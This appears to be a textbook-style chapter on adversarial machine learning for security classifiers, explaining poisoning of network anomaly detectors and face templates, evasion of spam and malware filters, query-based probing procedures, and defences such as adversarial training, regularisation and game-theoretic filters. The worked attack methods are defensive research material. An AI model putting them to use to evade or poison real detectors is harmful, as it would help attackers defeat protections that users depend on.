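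Whenever the designer retrains the detector on recent traffic, an attacker can poison it with packets that make a planned intrusion look normal later. These packets must not carry out the intrusion themselves, or the designer may notice and discard them. Because the detector counts bytes and ignores their order, an attacker can shuffle the bytes of an intrusion packet, which destroys its function but leaves all 256 byte counts unchanged.

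Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets from one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next day, plus 205 packets from real intrusions. To simulate the poisoning, they added samples to the training data that had the same 256 numbers as those intrusions. They scored the detectors the same way as the spam filters.

Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. Once about 1% of the training data (about 200 packets) was poisoned, γ = 0.5 performed worse, and its performance continued to drop. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until more than 30% of the data (about 8,600 packets) was poisoned.

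The large value of γ fails because it makes the SVM overfit. The learned function has a narrow peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones, so an intrusion that matches a poisoned packet looks normal. The 200 poisoned packets were about one per intrusion in the test, which helps explain why so few were enough. With the small value of γ, each packet affects a much wider area, and a few unusual packets have little effect among 20,000 normal ones.

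A designer should therefore accept slightly lower ordinary performance and choose γ = 0.01, unless an attacker cannot realistically supply even 1% of the training data. The simulation favored the attacker because the poisoning samples matched the later intrusions exactly. An attacker who was still unsure which intrusion to use would do worse.

### A face template that drifts

People's faces change as they age, so some face recognition systems update the stored record, or template, with images from successful logins. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) showed in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* that an attacker could use these updates to gradually replace the victim's template.

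Roli and colleagues describe the attack on a system whose template is the average of five images. The system logs the user in if a new image is similar enough to the template. If the image also passes a stricter similarity test, the system adds it to the five and drops the oldest. The attacker shows the camera a series of fake faces, such as printed photographs. Each fake is close enough to the current template to pass the stricter test, but looks a little more like the attacker.

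A simplified version puts faces on a line, with the victim at 0 and the attacker at 10. Suppose the system accepts any face within 4 of the template and updates from any face within 3. The first fake is at 3, which moves the average of the five images to 0.6. The next fake can then be at 3.6, which moves the average to 1.32. If the attacker continues in this way, and the victim doesn't log in and pull the template back, it moves as follows:

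| Images submitted | Template | Who can log in with their own face? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | victim |
| 3 | 2.2 | victim |
| 5 | 4.5 | neither |
| 7 | 6.3 | attacker |
| 13 | 10 | attacker |

The attacker gets in after 7 images, long before the template has become the attacker's face. In the experiment, Roli and colleagues similarly found that the attacker's chance of logging in was already high after half of the images, when the template was still a mixture of the two faces. The victim's chance of logging in also fell quickly, which could expose the attack, since a user who is locked out is likely to complain.

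An attacker who knew the victim's template needed fewer images than one who started from a similar photograph, perhaps taken from a social network, but both succeeded. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the updates help when none of the images come from an attacker.

These results come from one attacker, one victim and an early method of comparing faces. Later work addressed both limits. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) found in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* that the attack could also succeed against other matchers and against systems that store several templates per user. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) extended template poisoning to face recognition based on deep neural networks. It also proposed a detector that compares the directions in which successive images would move the template, and reported that this stopped the attacks without blocking legitimate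 updates. Designers therefore have to decide whether a successful login is enough evidence to change the template, or whether the system should check further first.

### What attack strength leaves out

These experiments measured performance at a given attack strength, but not how long an attack would take or what it would cost. The three from 2014 simulated their attacks without moulding fake fingers or sending network packets.

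The best spam filter forces a spammer to change more words, but a program can do this with almost no effort once somebody has written it. A designer therefore can't tell from the curves whether the extra work would delay the spammer by an hour or a month. The curves also depend on the data, which Biggio and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of testing by experiment. A different collection of emails or network packets could produce different curves and perhaps change which classifier performs best.

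### Rankings with and without attack since 2025

Recent studies have compared many more classifiers. In *EXE-Bench*, the broadest comparison in malware detection, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files. They scored ordinary performance by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They measured robustness by the area under each detector's security evaluation curve, scaled so that 1 is the best possible result. Attack strength on the curve was the number of bytes changed or inserted.

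The attacks left each program working. They overwrote an obsolete part of the file header, inserted bytes before the program's main content, or added pieces of harmless programs. Five of the detectors show how far the two scores can diverge:

| Detector | What it examines | Score without attack | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER GBDT | features designed by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | up to 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
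| NGramConv | up to 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| BBDnn | up to 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | the file drawn as a grey picture | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A designer with only the first score would have little reason to prefer one of these detectors to another. Yet MalConv, which ties with EMBER GBDT to two decimal places on that score, is far less robust. EMBER GBDT does rank first on both scores, so ordinary testing does not always lead to a bad choice.

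BBDnn's high robustness calls for caution because it reads only the first 100 KB of each file, and much of what the attacks inserted may have fallen outside that range. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an advantage. An attacker who knew about the limit would try to make changes within the first 100 KB.

Rankings also change in intrusion detection. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) trained 15 detectors on records of network connections. Alatawi used eight methods to generate attacks against one detector, a neural network that served as the surrogate for the other 14, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic let through.

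Five detectors tied for first place at 0.98 when the test set contained no altered attacks. Adding the altered attacks lowered their scores to between 0.82 and 0.86. Three detectors that had scored lower on the ordinary test then ranked above them. The best of these was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and fell from 0.96 to 0.91.

LightGBM's lead may come partly from a more sensitive threshold, since a detector that raises more alarms tends to catch more altered attacks. Alatawi's figures imply that LightGBM raised false alarms on about 6% of normal traffic, compared with about 1% for a random forest, which also combines decision trees and was one of the five original leaders. The 2014 experiments avoided this problem by comparing classifiers over the same range of false-alarm rates.

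But a different threshold can't explain the whole change. The detector that ranked second under attack, a small neural network, also had a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It caught 80% of attacks when the altered ones were included, while the original leaders caught 65% to 74%.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report a complete reversal, which they call the "False Champion Problem". They compared a random forest with two neural networks on 1.2 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. The attack shifted the features by small amounts. At the smallest shift, a single-step attack gave these accuracies:

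| Classifier | No attack | Smallest attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 99.36% | 85.0% |
| Feed-forward neural network | 99.06% | 95.5% |

The forest did worst even though the attacker had designed the changes to fool the feed-forward network. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the fixed thresholds in decision trees, where a tiny change to a feature can send an input down a different branch.

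That explanation is plausible, but the size of the collapse may be specific to this test. The attack could change every feature, including an identification number that the researchers' software had assigned to each connection. A real attacker can't directly choose that number, so a forest that relied on it would look more fragile than it is. LightGBM, which also uses decision trees, ranked first under attack in Alatawi's study, and EMBER GBDT, a LightGBM model, ranked first in the malware comparison. It is safer to conclude that the forest's 99.98% score gave no indication of its weakness in this test than that designers should avoid decision trees.

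The ranking of classifiers also depends on the attack. Under the strongest attack that Raj and colleagues tried, all three classifiers fell to between 28% and 30%, so the choice between them hardly mattered. In *SAGE*, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) tested ten defences for intrusion detectors against nine kinds of attack and found that none was best against all of them. A designer who ranks classifiers by security therefore has to specify the attack and its strength.

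Ordinary testing can also make a detector that has been strengthened against attacks look worse than others. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), one detector trained on simulated attacks was 96.24% accurate when nobody attacked. The most accurate detector reached 98.12%, although it declined to classify about 5% of the files. A designer choosing by this accuracy alone would reject the strengthened detector without learning how well it resisted attacks.

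Commercial products make comparison harder still, because they usually combine several detectors. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a three-stage system. The first stage compares a file with known signatures, and the second examines the file without running it. The third runs the file in an isolated environment and watches its behaviour, which is slow, so the system uses it only when the earlier stages are inconclusive. The researchers further reduced computation by training the later stages only on files that the earlier ones had not settled.

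In ordinary tests, this saving reduced detection only marginally. Simulated attacks showed that it also made the system easier to evade. The later stages were weaker because they had learned from fewer examples. And if an attacker could make the second stage confident that a malicious file was harmless, the system would never run the file.

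## How do simulated attacks make a classifier harder to evade?

A security evaluation curve shows how quickly a classifier fails, but the designer still has to correct the weakness. The easiest fix is to switch to a more robust candidate, as with the eight spam filters. If no candidate is more robust, the designer has to use the simulated attack to change how the classifier learns or makes decisions.

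### Correcting a filter for a computed attack

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) did this for naive Bayes, then the usual method in spam filtering. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then estimates how likely a new message's words would be in each. On a logarithmic scale, comparing the two likelihoods gives a weighted sum, much like the score of the six-word filter.

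The researchers first computed a simulated spammer's best attack. The spammer knew the filter completely, gained 20 units for each spam email delivered and lost 1 unit for each word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The researchers then corrected the filter's probabilities for this attack, without adding any attack emails to the training data. For each incoming message, the corrected filter identifies which spam emails the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up their probabilities.

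Suppose an email contains both "pills" and "meeting". These words occur together in 0.1% of legitimate mail and, before any attack, in 0.01% of spam, so an ordinary filter accepts the email. Suppose also that 5% of spam contains "pills" but not "meeting", and that adding "meeting" is the easiest way to disguise it. The corrected filter assumes spammers will add the word, so it estimates that 5.01% of spam will contain both. That is about 50 times the rate in legitimate mail, so the filter blocks the email.

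Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With their lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed this many spam emails:

| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Corrected filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
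| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The correction undid practically all the damage from added words. It also reduced false alarms from two legitimate messages to none, or to one in the synonym test. If every spammer who can disguise a message does so, a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

Assuming that spammers act rationally is risky outside the experiment. In the example, the corrected filter gives an email with "pills" alone a zero probability of being spam, because a rational spammer would have added "meeting". A spammer who never disguises anything would therefore get through. Dalvi and colleagues could not have seen this in their test, because they applied the computed attack to all the spam.

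They also let the two sides take turns. In each round, the spammer studied the current filter and attacked it again, and the filter corrected for the new attack. The corrected filter beat an ordinary one in every round, but the contest never settled when spammers attacked by adding words. Once they used a set of innocent words, those words stopped looking innocent, so the spammers dropped them until they looked innocent again, then went back to using them.

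### Adversarial training

Correcting probabilities works for naive Bayes because the filter is built from explicit probabilities. A more general repair is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on simulated attack examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

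θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. The loss L is large when the classifier is badly wrong. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over all the data.

The inner maximization simulates the attack by searching for the permitted change that does the most harm to each input while the classifier stays fixed. The outer minimization trains the classifier by searching for parameters that keep the loss low even after the worst change. For a spam filter, S would contain the changes a spammer can make to a spam email, and legitimate mail would stay unchanged.

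In practice the designer alternates between the two:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Attack the current classifier with each of them, usually by gradient steps like those of an evasion attack.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples, keeping the correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the adjusted classifier.

The fourth step matters because every adjustment to the classifier can move its weak points. If the designer generated attacks only once, against the original classifier, the training would not account for attackers who study the adjusted one.

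If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no change in S can make the classifier misclassify that input. This is stronger than resisting a list of known attacks, but it requires solving the inner problem exactly, which is usually infeasible for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues offered experimental evidence that gradient attacks come close. They attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They inferred that other attacks using gradients were unlikely to do much better, but allowed that rare changes with higher loss could exist. The guarantee also covers only changes in S, so a filter trained against 20 added words may still miss a message hidden in a picture.

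The designer has to test the hardened classifier again, and the surrogate that worked before may now be a poor choice. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, undefended surrogates worked far better than defended ones against undefended targets. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended surrogate reduced accuracy by 4.6 percentage points more than undefended ones did. The designer should therefore let the simulated attacker harden the surrogate too.

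### Why even weights help

For a linear filter, the designer can see the goal of adversarial training directly. The six-word filter has weights of +4, +2, +1 and +1 for its spam words and −3 and −1 for its good words. Suppose the designer changes the weights to +2 for each spam word and −2 for each good word, and leaves the constant at −2. The absolute weights still add up to 12, and the email with all four spam words still scores 8 − 2 = 6.

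Every useful change now lowers the score by exactly 2. Three changes bring it only to 0, so the spammer needs four changes instead of two. For the four spam emails used earlier to draw a security evaluation curve, the scores are:

| Spam words in the email | Original filter, no attack | Original filter, two changes | Hardened filter, no attack | Hardened filter, two changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
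| pills, cheap, offer, winner | 6 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| pills, cheap | 4 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| pills, offer | 3 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| cheap, offer, winner | 2 | −3 | 4 | 0 |

After two changes, the original filter catches none of these emails and the hardened one catches half. The training loss for a spam email is commonly max(0, 1 − score), which is zero when the score is at least 1. With no attack, the loss is zero for all four emails under both filters, so ordinary training cannot use these examples to choose between them. After the attacker's best two changes, the average loss is 3.75 for the original filter and 1.75 for the hardened one. A designer minimising the worst-case loss would choose the even weights.

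Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a general version of this result. Designers had long added a penalty on large weights during training, called regularisation, to stop a classifier from fitting accidents in its training data. Xu and colleagues showed that, for a linear SVM, such a penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker. Suppose an attacker can shift the training examples x₁ to x_m by amounts δ₁ to δ_m whose sizes add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, minimising the worst-case total loss gives the same classifier as minimising

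c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The sum is the ordinary loss on unaltered data. The term c‖w‖* is the most by which a shift of size c can move any score. The attack has disappeared from the calculation, so the designer gets the benefit of simulating it without generating a single attack example.

The form of the penalty depends on how the attacker's changes are measured:

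| What limits the attacker | Penalty, for c = 1 | Original filter | Hardened filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The total change over all words | largest absolute weight | 4 | 2 |
| The straight-line distance moved | square root of the sum of squared weights | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| The change to each word separately | sum of absolute weights | 12 | 12 |

The first row is closest to a spammer who can alter only a few words. Such a spammer targets the largest weight, so the designer should make it as small as possible. If six absolute weights must add up to 12, the largest is at least 2, and is exactly 2 only when all six are equal. The second row is the penalty used in the standard SVM, so many designers were already hardening their filters a little without intending to. In the third row, where the attacker can change every feature slightly at once, equal weights have no advantage. Hardening a classifier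 against one kind of change may therefore not help against another.

The theorem only approximates a spammer's attack, because it assumes one budget for the whole training set, whereas a spammer can alter every email. If each email has its own budget c, the term c‖w‖* moves inside each email's loss, which becomes max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + c‖w‖*). Training then differs from ordinary regularisation, but it still favours a small ‖w‖*, which limits how far the attacker can shift an email's score. Xu and colleagues also let features vary continuously, while a word is either present or absent.

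### Giving the attacker separate interests

Designers who prepare for the worst case assume that whatever hurts them helps the attacker equally. But a spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks a stranger's legitimate email, and loses money if the changes made to get spam past the filter ruin the advertisement. Designers may therefore give up accuracy unnecessarily by preparing for an attacker who only wants to cause errors.

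Prediction games give each side its own objective. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) uses a game in which the designer, as leader, commits to a filter first. The sender sees the filter and changes the mail to get more messages through while keeping the alterations small. The designer predicts the sender's best response to each possible set of filter weights, then picks the weights that do best after that response.

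A Nash game instead has both sides choose at the same time. Its solution is an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. This model suits a sender who cannot probe the filter before writing, but it requires the sender to be rational. The equilibrium must also be unique, because either side can do arbitrarily badly if the two prepare for different equilibria. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, proved that the equilibrium is unique if the penalties on large weights and on large changes to the mail are strong enough. When they weakened the penalties to an eighth or a sixteenth of the required level, some of their calculations did not converge or reached different answers.

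Both groups tested their filters on real mail that arrived after the training data, rather than on attacks they had simulated themselves. They used four collections, the largest with 169,612 emails that a mail provider had received between 2007 and 2010. In the main test, each filter learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection. The researchers then tested it on the remaining mail in order of arrival, divided into 20 periods. That gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The best Stackelberg filter had these results, counting only statistically significant differences:

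| Compared with | Better | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg filter that assumes the worst case | 48 | 9 |
| Nash version of logistic regression | 16 | 14 |

The third row supports giving the attacker separate interests. The fourth suggests that the choice between the two kinds of game mattered little. The simulated sender also sensibly concentrated its changes on spam, although the researchers had not built this in and it could alter legitimate mail on equal terms. In one setting, the Stackelberg sender added about 15 words to each spam email and removed about 18, but added and removed fewer than two in each legitimate one.

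Later spam is better test evidence than a simulated attack, because real spammers wrote it. But the tests cannot separate a filter's resistance to spammers from its resistance to ordinary drift. In the one collection that covered only a few months, all the methods performed about equally. A mail provider would also not train a filter on 400 emails and then use it unchanged for years, and the advantage of the game-based filters shrank as the training set grew to 3,200 emails.

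The designer also has to guess how much the sender loses by changing a message. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer tried to estimate this from the most recent mail available before the test period. Changing the assumed value hardly affected performance on that mail, but clearly affected performance on later mail. For their main tests, they gave each type of Nash filter the value that had generally done best on the recent mail.

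### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training separates the classes where there are examples, but the labels it gives to regions without examples are more or less accidental. An attacker can search these regions for an input that gets the label "legitimate". To counter this, a classifier can also use a rejection rule, which measures how far an input lies from the training examples and sends anything too far away to a person or a slower test.

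With the six-word filter, a spammer might produce an email containing "cheap", "offer", "winner", "meeting" and "thesis". If no training email combined these words, a rejection rule could catch it whatever its score. But if the spammer hides all the spam words and adds nothing, all six features are zero, as they are for an ordinary email that contains none of the six words. No rejection rule based on these features can tell the two apart, so the designer would need new features, such as one for misspellings. A stricter rule catches more attacks but also rejects more unusual legitimate mail.

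Attackers can also target the rejection rule. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, mixed handwritten digits with pictures of clothing. Classifiers trained on digits rejected the half of the inputs they were least certain about. The simulated attacker altered the digits to make the classifier wrong and uncertain, and altered the clothing to make it confident. At every attack strength, rejection worked better with the best classifiers hardened during training than with classifiers designed to undo the attack on each input as it arrived.

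### Defending in training or in operation

A different strategy from adversarial training is to train the classifier on ordinary data and undo attacks when inputs arrive. For each input, the system identifies the originals that an attacker might have turned into it and averages the classifier's predictions for them. Dalvi and colleagues' filter similarly identifies the spam emails that an attacker could have altered to produce a message.

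Arce and colleagues call this strategy "reactive" and hardening during training "proactive". In both strategies, the designer models the attacker before any attack has happened, so "reactive" here does not refer to the reactive arms race. The strategies differ in whether the classifier uses that model while it learns or while it operates.

Arce and colleagues proved that the two strategies do not in general give the same predictions, even if they use the same model of the attacker. They did so using a case simple enough to solve by hand. The original input x is a single number drawn from a bell curve centered at 0. The attacker stretches it slightly and adds random noise, so the system receives x′ = (1 + ε)x + noise. The system must predict y, which equals θx plus its own noise with variance σ², and it learns θ from one training example.

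The clearest difference appears when the system sees x′ = 0. The classifier defended in training treats the altered input as the one that determines y. Since θ × 0 = 0 whatever θ is, its only uncertainty about y is the noise, with variance σ². The classifier defended in operation allows for an original x that was not 0, so its variance is larger:

σ² + τ²(μ² + v).

Here τ² is the system's remaining uncertainty about x, and μ and v are the mean and variance of its estimate of θ. The two variances are equal only if τ² = 0, meaning the system can recover the original input exactly. If the system is at all uncertain about what the attacker did, the strategies give different results.

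The proof shows that the strategies differ, but not which is better. Arce and colleagues also compared them on handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy with no attack and under a 50-step gradient attack:

| Defence | No attack | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial training, half one-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with random noise, no unaltered examples | 84% | 58% |
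| One-step attacks with random noise, half unaltered examples | 96% | 67% |
| A varied mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| In operation, with fixed beliefs about the classifier's parameters | 87% | 77% |
| In operation, updating those beliefs for each input | 89% | 81% |

Defending in operation gave the best accuracy under this attack, but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points when there was no attack. Training on varied attacks did not reduce accuracy on ordinary digits and still resisted much of the attack. Standard adversarial training did poorly partly because it used a one-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues had already considered too weak. The ranking is provisional, because some defences with similarly good results later failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

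### The price in accuracy and computation

The hardened six-word filter is also less accurate in some ways. Suppose a legitimate email about a football match contains "winner" and none of the other five words. The original filter scores it 1 − 2 = −1 and delivers it. The hardened filter scores it 2 − 2 = 0 and blocks it. The original weights were uneven because, in this example, "pills" is much stronger evidence of spam than "winner". Evening them out makes the filter harder to evade by discarding some of that information.

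Image classifiers show how large the price can be. Fenaux and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the models in their study on pictures that nobody had attacked:

| Collection | Undefended models | Defended models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.02% (12 models) | 87.72% (66 models) |
| ImageNet | 75.78% (68 models) | 71.66% (17 models) |

On CIFAR-10, the defended models had about twice the error rate of the undefended ones, 12.3% against 6.0%. The two groups were different models, so differences in size and design may explain some of the gap. The digit experiment suggests that some of the lost accuracy is avoidable. With one-step attacks and random noise, keeping half of the training examples unaltered raised ordinary accuracy from 84% to 96% and also improved accuracy under attack.

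Whether training against simulated attacks is worth the lower performance when nobody attacks depends on how often attacks happen. In a separate experiment with simulated attacks, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer compared ordinary logistic regression with its Nash version. On the mail provider's emails, the Nash filter's F1 score was 0.033 lower without attacks and 0.013 higher under attack. By a rough calculation, it would be better only if the spammer attacked more than about 70% of the time. On a collection of mailing-list messages, its score was 0.003 lower without attacks and 0.018 higher under attack, so attacks about 15% of the time would be enough. A designer can make the same calculation from any two security evaluation curves.

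The other drawback is the extra computation. If the inner attack takes ten gradient steps, each training update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs, so each calculation takes more computation too. Training the Nash filters took up to 150 times as long as training their ordinary counterparts. For a linear filter, regularisation avoids nearly all of this extra computation.

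Hardening during training leaves the finished classifier as fast as before, while defending in operation adds work to every prediction. The versions that Arce and colleagues tested have to keep the whole training set available and compare each new input with all of it. With 60,000 training images and ten sampled versions of the classifier, labeling one digit would take 600,000 comparisons. The researchers therefore concentrated their experiments on hardening during training.

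## How much does the extra effort slow the attacker down?

Hardening costs the designer accuracy and computation, and in return the attacker has to work harder. But a program can change four words in an email as easily as two, so the designer needs to know which kinds of work cost an attacker time or money. There are four main kinds:

- learning about the classifier, for example by collecting emails and training a surrogate
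- querying it, by sending trial inputs and seeing which ones get through
- altering the input
- losing some of the attack's value, as when a misspelled advertisement sells less

The attacker does most of the learning and querying before the attack starts, but may have to repeat some of it after the defender repairs the classifier. The attacker must also alter every message, and loses some of the attack's value each time. For example, a spammer who hides the product's name loses sales that automation cannot recover. A defence that only forces the attacker to make more queries delays the attack, but a defence that removes enough of the attack's value can make it not worth running.

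### Counting queries and changes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proposed the first formal measure of this effort. Their attacker can submit any input but sees only the label, and starts with one input that the classifier labels malicious and one that it labels legitimate. The attacker also has an ideal input x⁰, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch. Any other input x costs

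Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ|,

where cᵢ is the harm done by changing feature i. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier labels legitimate. If every change costs 1, this is 2 for the original six-word filter and the email with all four spam words, and 4 for the hardened filter.

The second part of the measure is the number of queries the attacker needs to find an input close to that minimum. Lowd and Meek count a type of classifier as learnable by the attacker if this number grows only polynomially with the number of features, for instance as its square or cube. If it grew exponentially, for instance by doubling with every added feature, it would soon be more than any attacker could make.

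They proved that linear classifiers are learnable in this sense. If features can vary continuously, the attacker first finds an input just on the legitimate side of the boundary, then changes one feature at a time until the label flips, which reveals the relative size of each weight. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and the attacker can get as close to this attack as desired.

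Words are harder, because each is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. But a spammer does not need to know this for every word. If all changes cost the same, the following procedure finds an attack with at most twice the minimum number of changes:

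1. Start from a legitimate email that gets through, and list its differences from the ideal spam email.
2. Undo the differences one at a time, and keep each undoing that still gets through.
3. Try to replace two of the remaining differences with one new one, and keep any replacement that gets through.
4. Repeat until neither step helps.

Here is the procedure applied to the original six-word filter, starting from an email that contains only "meeting" and "thesis". The spammer sees the filter's labels but not its scores.

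| Trial email | Score | Label | Changes from the ideal email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting email | −6 | legitimate | 6 |
| Restore "pills" | −2 | legitimate | 5 |
| Restore "cheap" | 0 | spam, so undo | 5 |
| Restore "offer" | −1 | legitimate | 4 |
| Restore "winner" | 0 | spam, so undo | 4 |
| Remove "meeting" | 2 | spam, so undo | 4 |
| Remove "thesis" | 0 | spam, so undo | 4 |
| Restore "cheap" and "winner", hide "pills" | −2 | legitimate | 3 |
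| Remove "thesis" | −1 | legitimate | 2 |

After eight trials, the spammer has the same two changes that the greedy attack found with perfect knowledge. This order of trials was lucky, and another could take longer. The guarantee comes from the replacement step. If some accepted email had fewer than half as many changes as the current one, its most helpful change would lower the score by more than the two least helpful current changes combined. The spammer could then still make a replacement, so the procedure would not have stopped.

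Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, another way of setting the weights of a linear classifier. The simulated spammer could alter words from one of three lists, and the researchers ran each combination 1,000 times. The median results were:

| Words the spammer could alter | Filter | Words changed | Queries |
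| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common | naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common | maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

The attacks needed at most 50% more word changes than the minimum, and usually no more than 17% extra. These figures exclude 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, where the spammer never found a first word that changed the label. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of emails.

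Getting past the naive Bayes filter took two to three times as many queries and word changes as getting past the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights. Evening out the weights may therefore make a filter slower to probe, as well as forcing the spammer to change more words. The spammer can also make fewer queries in exchange for more word changes. Against naive Bayes, using only the 1,000 most common words cut queries by about 90% but raised the number of changed words from 23 to 34.

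The time a spammer needs to send 261,000 queries depends on the mail provider's limits, not on the classifier's weights. At one trial email a second, the spammer finishes in three days. If the provider accepts only 100 a day from each sender, a spammer with one account needs about seven years, but one with 1,000 accounts needs only about three days.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the polynomial result to any classifier for which either the malicious or the legitimate inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Examples include linear classifiers and detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal traffic. The attacker searches directly for an input that gets through and is close to the one they wanted to send, without working out where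 the boundary lies, which is hard in general.

An example with ten continuous features shows why convexity helps. Suppose the malicious inputs form the convex set and the attacker wants to minimize the total change over all features. The inputs with a total change of at most 4 form a shape with 20 corners, each of which raises or lowers a single feature by 4. If the classifier labels all the corners malicious, convexity makes everything between them malicious too, so no attack with a total change of 4 or less can work. If it labels any corner benign, that corner is a working attack. Each round of testing corners takes at most 20 queries. An attacker who has an attack with a total change of 16, and knows that none works with less than 1, can get within 19% of the minimum in four rounds, or at most 80 queries.

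A designer therefore cannot make a linear filter exponentially hard to probe by choosing its weights well. But these bounds assume that the attacker can turn any list of features into a real input. They also assume that the classifier stays the same during the search, as *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) acknowledges. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether knowledge of the current classifier would help against a retrained one. If not, the attacker has to search again after every repair, and the designer can gain by slowing the search or speeding up the repair.

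### Search time and repair time

A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, puts the two together. Let F be the search time, which the attacker needs to find a working attack, and R the repair time, from the attack's first use until the designer has stopped it. Suppose there is one attacker, who starts searching again after each repair. Each round then lasts F + R days, and the classifier is beaten for R of them, so the share of time it is beaten is

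R / (F + R).

| | Search time F | Repair time R | Share of time beaten | Rounds a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5 days | 10 days | 67% | 24 |
| Slower search | 20 days | 10 days | 33% | 12 |
| Faster repair | 5 days | 2.5 days | 33% | 49 |

Making the search four times as long protects users exactly as much as making the repair four times as fast, but it leaves the designer with about 12 emergencies a year instead of 49. If each one takes an analyst two days, that is 24 days of work instead of 98. The designer has to weigh those saved days against the accuracy that hardening loses and the computation it requires.

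The attacker's return is also the same in both cases. At the starting point, each day of searching yields two days of successful attack. After either improvement, it yields half a day. Suppose a spammer spends $200 a day on searching and earns $300 a day while the attack works. The return on each day of searching drops from $600 to $150, which is less than the search costs, so a rational spammer gives up. If the spammer earned $1,000 a day, the return after either improvement would still be $500, so neither would be enough to stop the attacks.

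Real attackers may start looking for the next attack while the current one still works. If the new attack survives the repair, then at the starting point they always have a replacement ready, and the classifier is beaten all the time. With both improvements, it is beaten 50% of the time. Attackers can also divide the work. If four of them share a search that would take one person 20 days, it takes five days, and the designer is back at the starting point.

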